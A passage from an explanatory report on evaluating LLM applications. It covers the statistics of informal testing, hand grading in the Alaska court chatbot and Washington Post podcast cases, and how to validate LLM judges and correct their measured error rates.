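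Chatting is even less useful for showing that a new prompt has made a rare fault rarer. Suppose a developer hopes that a rewrite has cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and then has twenty conversations without a failure. That result is only about 1.2 times as likely at 1% as at 2%, so it is very weak evidence that the rewrite worked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Doubling the odds in favour of the lower rate takes 138 trials without a failure, and raising them tenfold takes 458.

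Even large automated tests are too small to reliably catch extremely rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula, a simulation of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when the chance is very small. They then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of queries increases. Their forecasts worked for some behaviours at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested, but the method is much more involved than informal chatting.

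### Why real chats do worse than the formula

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that test inputs resemble those in real use. Kaur treats both as conditions for drawing conclusions from a test, and informal chatting usually meets neither.

Most testers have a few favourite questions and return to them after every change. Suppose the shop assistant always fails on 2% of the questions customers ask and always succeeds on the rest. A tester who asks five questions four times each has had twenty chats but has sampled only five questions. The chance of missing the fault is then 0.98⁵, or 90%, instead of the 67% it would be with twenty different questions.

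Developers also know which documents the product can search and which words those documents use, so they ask questions it can answer. Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed struggled to imagine what users would ask, and some teams tested only the "happy path", where the user does what the designer expected. For example, a team might test a customer who gives an order number and asks for a refund, but not one who pastes in an email about two orders and asks whether a kettle is dangerous.

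A tester may not recognise a failure even when it appears. If nobody on the team found the training chatbot patronizing, the same team would not have discovered the problem by chatting with it more. If a tester notices a share *d* of the failures that occur, the chance of finding nothing rises to (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. A tester who notices half of them will miss a fault that occurs in 2% of chats in 82% of twenty-chat sessions, and needs 299 chats for a 95% chance of catching it.

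Developers can also mistake a response that satisfies the user for a failure. A practitioner who works on a voice interface for cars described sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted.

A tester who looks for weak points can do much better than these figures suggest, because *p* in the formula is the failure rate on the tester's own inputs, and choosing difficult inputs can raise it. Lee and Kahng measured this with prompts for moderating online comments. They wrote fixed rules for four imaginary reviewers with different policies, then counted how often the moderator's decision broke a reviewer's rules. When they asked a model for typical user comments, 3.1% exposed a failure. The rate rose to 49.7% when they asked for comments that would make the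 moderator fail, and to 63.5% with their own method, which looks for cases that the current instructions leave unclear.

At 3.1%, a tester would find nothing in twenty independent attempts about half the time, while at 63.5%, they would almost always find something in five. The reviewers were sets of rules, and moderation involves many borderline cases, so the exact percentages may not apply to a refund assistant. They still suggest that choosing better questions can help more than asking many more ordinary ones. However, a failure found this way reveals little about how many customers will encounter it.

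### The same answer for a beginner and an expert

Developers also bring their own preferences to a vibe check, and these can differ sharply from those of their users. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds, about how they compare models by feel. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models informally, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

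The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, news articles, Reddit and YouTube. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answers. They then automated this process to test whether it changed which model ranked higher.

The researchers took 100 programming problems from each of two benchmarks and described four imaginary users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem to suit each user. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. Four pairs of models then answered the original, personalised and control versions.

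If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the two answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work. The researchers weighted these qualities differently for each user. They also gave the judges each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on only 3% of the original problems from one benchmark. It won 77% with personalised prompts, compared with 6% with the control wording. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91% to 58% with personalised prompts. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's answers tended to be short, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its work like a tutor. A beginner might well prefer those explanations when GPT-5.1's prompt doesn't mention that the user is a beginner. Personalisation did not change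 the results for every pair of models. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-14B 54% of the time for the beginner with all three kinds of prompt.

The jump from 3% to 77% should be treated with caution because GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, answered them and served as one of the judges. Results were mostly similar when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts instead, which removes the concern about rewriting. The researchers also asked six graduate students to compare some answers from the point of view of the beginner or the advanced developer. The students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was lower on the personalised prompts, but the students saw only eight of those comparisons, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive.

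The results on the original prompts are therefore better supported and more relevant to developers. In another pairing, which the students did check, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on 9% of the original problems for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. The prompts were identical, and only the imagined reader changed. If real users differ anything like this, experienced programmers who choose a model for a beginners' coding tutor from their own impressions could easily pick the wrong one, and more chatting would only make them more confident in that choice.

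The study simulated users choosing between models on single programming questions. It did not follow a team from an informal test to a release, so none of this shows that vibe checks predict how well a product will do.

### A necessary adaptation or a defect

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to how LLMs behave, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. One practitioner called them "irreplaceable". The researchers contrast their view with two earlier studies that they say treat reliance on manual testing as a problem to solve. One is the Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues. The other, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), draws on interviews with 18 people who worked on text-generating systems before ChatGPT and a survey of 61.

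The earlier studies are less critical of human judgement than this contrast suggests. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 71% of respondents considered manual inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 50% for automatic metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues quote a remark about an "in-between phase" as evidence that the earlier study treated manual methods as a stopgap, but the speaker was talking about automatic metrics. Zhou and colleagues objected mainly to how casually people inspected outputs. Of the 77% of respondents who often read outputs by hand, only 38% often followed a formal method. Zhou and colleagues also warned that practitioners may not resemble the system's eventual users.

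Nahar and colleagues are more critical and describe manual testing as "labor-intensive and inefficient", but one of their interviewees said that the work couldn't be fully automated because it "requires us to keep our brain on". Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of the Microsoft figures. They present 76.6% as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, when it is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort. They also write that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation, when 36.3% is the share of respondents who reported a lack of it.

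Vibe checks are arguably most necessary when a team doesn't yet know what a good answer looks like. Nobody could have written a test for a character's voice before hearing a few attempts, and the researcher at the educational platform discovered his criteria by noticing what he disliked. Testers can also notice problems that the existing scores miss, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

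People rely on manual testing in all three studies, which Van der Maden and colleagues take as a sign that it may be inherent to evaluating LLMs. This argument is weaker, because people would also keep testing manually if they lacked the time or money for anything better. Several of those interviewed were unhappy with their own methods, and eleven were trying to make them more systematic. The study also relies on practitioners' own accounts of their work. The researchers recruited them partly through professional networks, and did not watch them test or count the faults that vibe checks found.

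Unpredictable output, which Van der Maden and colleagues also point to, is a better reason to count results than to trust impressions. A developer learns little from one good chat with a feature that works "two times in five", as one practitioner put it.

The evidence for calling manual testing a defect is also incomplete, because neither earlier study measured which faults it missed or compared it with an alternative that could assess the same qualities. An automatic check costs less than paying a person, but the saving doesn't help if the check can't detect whether a character sounds right.

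A small experiment by Lee and Kahng comes closer to a fair comparison, because people made the judgements in both conditions. Sixteen students wrote prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site, with up to ten minutes per site. For one site, they invented their own test comments. For the other, they used a tool that suggested difficult comments, had them explain why each wrong decision was wrong, generated similar cases and reran the saved tests after each revision of the prompt.

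With the tool, 51.9% of the test comments exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% of those the students invented. Prompts developed with the tool also matched the students' own decisions more closely on 20 real comments, with an average F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.56 without it. F1 reaches 1 only when a prompt flags every comment the student would flag and no others. The tool also suggested wording for the prompts, so better tests may explain only part of the improvement. And the students labelled the 20 comments after using each version, so the tool's examples may already have changed their opinions.

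Even so, the experiment separates judging outputs from inventing tests, which the dispute tends to combine. The students still decided which comments were acceptable, and no metric could have made that decision for them. But they found more failures when they didn't have to think up every test themselves, and they kept those tests for the next version of the prompt. Human judgement may be necessary for many LLM applications, but developers can exercise it without inventing new tests each time and forgetting the results.

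## Grading answers by hand: the Alaska courts and the Washington Post

A saved set of questions is useful only if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Grading answers about inheritance law or checking the accuracy of a news summary usually takes a lawyer or an editor. The Alaska Court System and the *Washington Post* both had people grade outputs before release. The court's project took at least a year longer than planned. The newspaper released its product after most of the graded outputs had failed.

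### A probate assistant for Alaska

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) is a chatbot for people without a lawyer who are going through probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The Alaska court system developed AVA with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises courts across the United States. AVA searches material from the court system's self-help web pages, writes an answer from what it finds and links to the relevant pages.

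The project was supposed to take three months. According to NCSC, its consultant Aubrie Souza told NBC News that it had reached "well over a year and three months" because of the due diligence required. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, reported that AVA was in its final testing phase in February 2025. The court released it in January 2026.

Team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was, according to Court Leader (2026), a website for court managers that interviewed the team for its podcast. LawDroid then revised the system so that its answers stayed closer to the content the court had approved, and the team tested again. In a second article, Runyon lists the court's team as the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, who were needed to review content, test the system and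 give feedback. Such a project commonly takes about 30% of each member's time.

The first round of testing exposed errors that a layperson could easily miss. According to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a webinar with the developers, AVA sometimes inferred incorrect legal principles. For example, a court page might explain how to distribute personal property without opening an estate case, and a chatbot might infer that the same procedure works for a house. The answer would sound reasonable and link to a real court page. Runyon adds that AVA's answers were inconsistent. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*, which summarises reporting by NBC News, describes a cruder error in which AVA invented a law school in Alaska.

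The team responded by limiting the material AVA could use and checking every reference before adding it. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that this "dramatically reduced" invented answers, but gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

In February 2025 the team was still choosing between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing them for accuracy and tone. The developers of Beagle+, a similar chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, reported that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. To find out whether a change of model helps, graders have to read a new set of answers.

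### From 91 questions to 16

Court Leader reports that the team began with 91 questions and, after several rounds, narrowed them to 15 for continued quality control. The lists it published as *AVA Test Questions* (2026) differ slightly. The long version has 89 numbered questions, two of which repeat earlier ones word for word, and the short version has 16. The team may have used other drafts, but by either count it kept fewer than a fifth of the questions.

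Court Leader gives no reason for cutting the list from 91 questions to 16, but the most likely one is the graders' time. Suppose an attorney needs five minutes to read an answer, compare it with the court's web pages and record a verdict. One pass through 91 questions would take about seven and a half hours, and one pass through 16 would take 80 minutes. If the team compares two models and asks each question three times because the answers vary, the long list would take more than 45 hours and the short one eight. An attorney who can spend 30% of a 40-hour week on the project, or 12 hours, would need nearly a month for the long list and less than a week for the short one.

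Only five of the sixteen questions on the Court Leader list appear word for word in the longer list. Most of the others are rewordings, and a couple, such as how to close a probate case, have no close match. The team kept "Which creditors do I pay first?" and added "Which bills do I pay first?" Asking both is an easy way to check that AVA gives the same advice to someone who doesn't know the legal term.

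Many of the dropped questions were specific to life in Alaska or to messy family situations. The long list had six questions about inherited fishing permits and boats, several about filing from another town or state, and others about relatives who took things from a house or refused to leave it. The short list covers none of these subjects.

The cut also removed questions that AVA was never meant to answer in full. One entry on the long list is "My husband hits me." The next asks how to get a protective order, and two others ask AVA to act as the person's lawyer. The Alaska Court System explains in its FAQ, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, that AVA can't represent anyone or answer questions about other types of cases. When a person is in danger, AVA should recognise the situation and direct them to help. A new model could get worse at this while answering all sixteen remaining questions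 correctly.

The court also warns users that AVA may make mistakes and asks them to check its answers against the linked pages. The warning is reasonable, and the links make checking fairly quick, but this leaves part of the grading to people who came to the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. A newly bereaved person may not notice that a page describes an exception that doesn't apply to them.

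The Alaska Court System still offered AVA on its website in May 2026. It keeps transcripts of users' questions and AVA's answers to improve the service, and says it may have an outside organisation audit the answers and publish a report. The FAQ doesn't name the model behind AVA, so users can't tell when the model changes.

### The Washington Post's podcast scripts

On 10 December 2025, the *Washington Post* announced "Your Personal Podcast", a feature of its mobile app. Listeners choose the topics, length and AI hosts, and the software turns the paper's journalism into a script and reads it aloud. Because the scripts vary from listener to listener, editors can't approve each one as they would an article, so they can grade only a sample and hope it represents the rest.

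The Washington Post graded sample scripts in three rounds of internal review. Tani (2025) published details of the review in *‘Iterate through’*, on the news site Semafor. Testers gave each script a pass, meaning it was publishable, or a fail. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

The Post designed its grading to produce a high failure rate. It told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, because it wanted the fullest possible list of problems. A mispronounced name might count the same as an invented quotation. Tani does not report how many scripts the testers read, or how many human-written scripts would have failed under the same rule. The results therefore do not show that more than two-thirds of the podcasts contained serious errors.

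But even a small share of serious errors would matter to a newspaper. If only one failed script in ten contained an invented quotation, 7% to 8% of all scripts would still contain one. A more useful grading sheet would have counted serious errors separately, so that the Post could refuse to release the product over invented quotations while tolerating some odd pronunciation.

The published range also omits the order of the results, so it doesn't show whether the developers were making progress, with failures falling from 84% in the first round to 68% in the third, or whether the changes between rounds were making the scripts worse. The reviewers concluded that more small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". Their judgement is better evidence than the percentages because they had presumably read the failed scripts.

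The product review team still recommended releasing the podcasts. It proposed to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom after release and to label them as a work in progress that could contain errors.

Staff found such errors within 48 hours. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, cited four sources in reporting that the podcasts mispronounced words, attributed quotations to the wrong people, made some quotations up and presented a source's opinion as the paper's position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that a serious newspaper would withdraw the tool immediately. According to Darcy (2025), in *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’*, complaints began to fill the newsroom's standards channel early on the morning after the announcement.

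These reports show that serious faults remained in the released version, but not how often listeners encountered errors, because they come from staff who were alarmed by the product. The testers had found the problem, and the company had a written warning that the scripts fell short of its standards.

### The case for releasing an experiment

The *Post* defended the release as a normal stage of product development. Bailey Kattleman, its head of product and design, had called the podcasts "an experimental product in a lot of ways". A spokesperson told Tani that the feature was in beta and that products launch fully only if they prove successful for customers. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the *Post* held to this position after the test results became public.

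This defence has some merit. Graders in an office can't find out whether subscribers want a personalised podcast, how long it should be or whether they will come back to it the next day. A developer that waits for a perfect script may never learn whether anyone would listen. A product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that personalisation was among the features users most often requested.

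However, live use is a poor way to find invented quotations. Listeners have little reason to doubt a made-up remark spoken in a fluent voice, and may still rate the episode highly. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, but people can't do that while driving, and anyone who reads every source article has little need for the podcast. AVA's users can check answers more easily because they read them as text with the links beside it.

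The spokesperson also judged success differently from the newsroom, since a podcast can be popular with customers and still be unfit to publish. Tani's reports don't mention a pass rate required for the scripts before release. If the paper had none, it was in much the same position as the software team that had a groundedness score of 0.5 and no plan for acting on it, except that the paper's graders had already given a fairly clear answer.

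Rather than release the podcasts or abandon them, the Washington Post could have tested demand with staff, or with a small group of subscribers who had agreed to report errors. It could also have used a program to remove any quotation whose exact words didn't appear in the source article. This wouldn't catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, but it would remove the most obvious fabrications without further changes to the prompt.

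Who made the decision may help explain why the two organisations acted so differently. In Alaska, the staff attorneys who reviewed answers were on the same small team as the court administrator. At the *Post*, the product side recommended the release, and senior newsroom staff objected afterwards. The newspaper was also under commercial pressure because it had lost many subscribers, whereas a court has no competitor that might release a probate chatbot first.

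This evidence does not show that AVA was the more accurate product when it was released. The court's questions and the *Post*'s failure rates are public, but the court's grades, the *Post*'s scripts and the number of scripts graded are not. Futurism's headline attributes the court's decision to "dramatically lowering expectations", so the longer testing period may have ended partly because the team accepted a lower standard.

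### What sixteen questions can and cannot show

A short fixed list of questions is good at catching known errors that return. Suppose AVA once gave the wrong order for paying creditors, LawDroid corrected it, and months later a new model or a revised web page brought the mistake back. An attorney who asked the same question and compared the answer with the approved one would probably notice at once. Without the saved question, the team would have to remember the earlier error to check for it.

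Cutting the list also makes it practical to ask each question several times. Asking sixteen questions five times each produces 80 answers, fewer than asking the original 91 once. Repetition helps catch inconsistent answers, because an error that occurs a third of the time will usually appear at least once in five attempts but would probably be missed in a single attempt.

Good grades on the test questions are weak evidence of how well AVA answers other questions. Sixteen correct answers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, even if the questions were a random sample of what users ask. But the team chose the questions rather than sampling them, and LawDroid had spent several rounds improving AVA's answers to them, so AVA probably does worse on other questions than its grades suggest.

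Testing with single questions also doesn't show how AVA handles a conversation. AVA can ask users to clarify their situation and may remember what they asked earlier. In one question on the long list from Court Leader, the user asks how long they can keep doing "that" before having to sell or transfer a permit, which makes sense only after a question about leasing a fishing permit. All sixteen questions on the short list stand alone, so AVA could pass them even if it loses track mid-conversation of which parent died or which sibling the court appointed.

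The court could test AVA on more questions without grading the whole long list each time by keeping the sixteen as a fixed core and adding a different dozen from the list in each round, always including a few that AVA should decline. Since the release, it has also had transcripts, which are a better source of questions than its staff's imagination. An attorney who reads fifty randomly chosen conversations a month will find subjects nobody thought to include, and can add the ones AVA handled badly to the fixed core.

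The small organisation behind Beagle+ had legal experts review more than 5,300 of the tool's interactions and correct the errors they found. Runyon reports 99% accuracy in legal conversations after repeated testing but doesn't explain how the reviewers defined an accurate answer. At five minutes each, 5,300 reviews would take about 440 hours, or about 37 weeks for one Alaskan attorney working 30% of full time. Few deployers can spare that much time, so many have another model read the answers first.

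## Using a model to grade the answers

An attorney who spends five minutes on each answer can grade about a hundred in a working day. A language model can grade thousands, which helps explain why about half of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues relied on model-based grading. But an LLM judge is itself a prompted model and makes mistakes, so a team has to compare its grades with people's before relying on them.

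### How a team builds a judge

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has an assistant that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Hamel Husain, a consultant on the project, describes in his hamel.dev guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* how the team built a judge for the assistant.

The team first needs a varied set of outputs. If the application has no real users yet, a language model can write the questions, but the application itself has to answer them, because the judge will grade those answers.

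An expert then grades the outputs. At Honeycomb, Phillip Carter marked each query good or bad and wrote a critique. One user asked for the slowest trace (the record of a single request's path through a system). The assistant's query would have charted the longest duration over time without identifying the trace, so Carter marked it bad. Husain prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear.

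Next, someone writes the judge's instructions. Honeycomb's instructions described the query language, gave some guidelines and included several of Carter's graded examples. They required the judge to write a critique before giving its verdict.

To compare the judge with the expert, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of the judge's verdicts, Carter added his own, and Husain revised the judge's instruction where the two differed. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter about 50% of the time.

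A judge can do well on the examples that shaped its instruction and worse on new ones. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a later guide by Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, therefore recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and splitting them into three groups. The team may include 10% to 20% in the instruction, uses 40% to 45% to revise it, and keeps the rest hidden until a final check. That check measures the catch rate (the share of bad answers that the judge rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good answers that it rejects). Husain's checklist, skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), says the judge should catch more than 90% of bad answers and pass more than 90% of good ones before the team runs the final check.

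Even a careful final check gives only a rough estimate when the hidden set is this small. If the set contains 40 bad answers and the judge catches 28, its measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

The team runs the judge on everything only after that. The guide advises building a separate judge for each type of failure, and using ordinary code instead wherever it can check the result. For example, if an assistant has to add a contact, a program can check that the database contains exactly one matching record.

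### People change their criteria as they grade

This procedure works best if the expert already knows what a good answer looks like. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out while grading, a problem they called "criteria drift".

In a tool called EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the prompt under test and suggests criteria for grading the outputs, which the user can edit. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as Python code or as an instruction for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those grades.

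Nine practitioners who had built LLM products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The sample application asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, excluding hashtags, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, required the entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

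The hashtag rule caused more trouble because two participants interpreted it differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other was happy for it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched the output for a hash character and so suited only the second participant. More grading could not have helped the first, because every version of the check had the same fault.

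One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A judge fitted to those grades would apply a rule the participant no longer believed in.

Shankar and colleagues argue that grading criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs people have seen. Their study is weak evidence that criteria never settle. The sessions were short, and most participants were grading somebody else's application, so they had little reason to start with firm views. But even Carter, an expert on his own company's product, said that reading the judge's critiques made him realise he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases.

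Standards can also shift between sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compared two waves of ratings of research ideas. Participants rated some control ideas in both, so the researchers could separate changes in standards from changes in the ideas. A team could do the same by having its expert regrade twenty old answers every few months without seeing the earlier grades. If many grades change, the judge's labels are out of date too.

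### How often judges agree with people

Judge models do well when they are given the correct answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge model to compare reported security flaws with records of known vulnerabilities. Its verdicts matched those of two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports.

A model that is given the correct answer can still grade too strictly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions against the official ones and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but also failed 15% of the correct ones, including some that were accurate but vague.

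Models that grade without a reference answer are often too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge the feedback. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

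Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can be much better judges, but they can still be lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a policy assistant for students on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human graders gave 1.24. For groundedness, the averages were almost the same, at 1.67 and 1.63.

Matching averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. A common measure of that disagreement is Cohen's kappa:

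$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is how often the two graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, kappa (weighted to count near misses as partial agreement) was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness.

Kappa also helps readers interpret a plain agreement percentage. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), a model judging a company support assistant agreed with experts 88% of the time on whether an answer contained invented content. Kappa would be 0.76 if the model and the experts had each passed half the answers, but only 0.33 if they had each passed 90%, because they would then have agreed 82% of the time by chance.

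The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chat answers, GPT-4o agreed with them 83.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Opus 95.6%. A team that chose its judge using only MT-Bench would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

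Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 percentage points. That correction can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70, and the best judge's was 0.51. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

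Some judges give the same wrong verdict every time. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position about 62% of the time, even though its verdicts barely changed when the test was repeated. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. Earlier research had found a preference for longer answers to be a serious problem, but it was tiny in all 21 models. Grading one answer at a time avoids the order problem.

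In a 2024 Microsoft survey by Nahar and colleagues, 65.6% of respondents reported that LLM-based evaluations were unreliable and often had to be run several times to tell whether a failure was real.

Reversing the meaning of the grading criterion can reveal whether a judge is applying it at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations. Every verdict should have reversed, but the judge changed only 16.8% of its verdicts on answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% on those written by Meta's Llama. It was probably grading by its general impression of the answer. A team can run the same test on its own judge in an afternoon.

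### Correcting the failure rate

A judge's errors distort the score it produces, but a team that has measured those errors can correct for them. Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of bad answers and wrongly fails a share *a* of good ones. If the true failure rate is *f*, the judge will fail a share *r* of all answers:

$$r = sf + a(1-f)$$

Solving for *f* gives the corrected failure rate:

$$f = \frac{r-a}{s-a}$$

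*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests.

Suppose the shop assistant's judge catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly fails 3% of good ones. If it fails 8% of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.70 − 0.03), or about 7.5%. The two rates are close only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. Among 1,000 answers, it misses about 22 bad ones and wrongly fails about 28 good ones. Roughly a third of the answers it fails are therefore good, so its list of failures is much less accurate than its score.

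| True failure rate | Share the judge fails | Share of its flags that are real | Bad answers missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 19% | 30 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 55% | 150 |
| 7.5% | 8.0% | 65% | 225 |
| 30% | 23.1% | 91% | 900 |

If 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, the judge flags 70 of those 100. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 good answers, so only about 19% of its flags are correct. These errors make the judge overstate the rate of bad answers when the true rate is low and understate it when the true rate is high.

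The correction depends heavily on the grader's false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is small. If the grader flags 8% of outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1% would imply a true failure rate of about 10%, while a false-alarm rate of 6% would imply about 3%. A sample of fifty good answers is too small to tell these two cases apart. Measuring a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 good answers, far more than the guides recommend.

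Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers, wrongly fails 10% of correct ones and passes 30% of all answers. A team would need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even if the judge could grade unlimited answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing how many more correct and wrong answers to label according to which kind of error adds more uncertainty.

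The labelled set can have a different mix of good and bad answers than real use does, because the formula treats the two groups separately. But the judge's error rates have to stay the same. If a new version of the shop assistant makes subtler mistakes, the judge may catch only half of them, and the old correction will make the new version look too good.

Changes to the judge can also look like changes to the product. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces this problem by switching to a smaller judge model, and separately by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it is undecided between two scores. A team can detect such changes by having the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers. If the scores fall, the product can't be the cause, because the answers are the same as before.

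Developers still need the correction after they improve the judge's instructions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites evidence that judges still make errors after developers have optimised the prompts or trained the judges on human labels.

### What judges miss

A judge can't verify a fact without access to the evidence. If the shop assistant's search returns last year's refund policy, a judge that sees the same passage will probably rate the answer as well grounded. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar gap in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent sometimes quoted a wrong price, but its judge didn't compare the price with the contents of the cart, which ordinary code could do.

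Judges can also share faults with the model they grade. If both wrongly treat a discount code as valid for kettles, the judge will pass the mistake. Using another company's model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Judges also tend to favour text they generated themselves, according to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

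Adding judges helps only a little if they miss the same errors. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%.

Husain and Shankar think it is usually fine to use the same model for the product and the judge, as long as the judge agrees with people on the hidden examples. This is reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether the assistant handed a customer over to a human when it should have. It is riskier for factual errors, because if the product and the judge make the same mistake, developers can catch it from the human labels only if the person grading knows the truth.

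Finally, judges miss qualities that their instructions don't mention. The coffee agent's judge had three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. People who read the test conversations found 30 recurring problems, half of which fell outside these categories, such as problems with keeping track of the cart or handling allergies. In one test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy, but the judge recorded problems in this kind of conversation under brand voice.

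In 220 test conversations, the judge model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described faults in the cart or the order confirmation, but the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. None of the notes blocked a release, because the release check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the release check flagged none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this was mostly due to missing categories and the way the judge was connected to the release check, so the result provides little evidence of how many defects a properly connected judge would catch. The team also generated the conversations to include many difficult situations, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary customers. They propose adding the missing categories, letting those categories block a release, and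 showing the judge how the cart changes during the conversation, but had not yet tested these changes.

### Why teams use judges anyway

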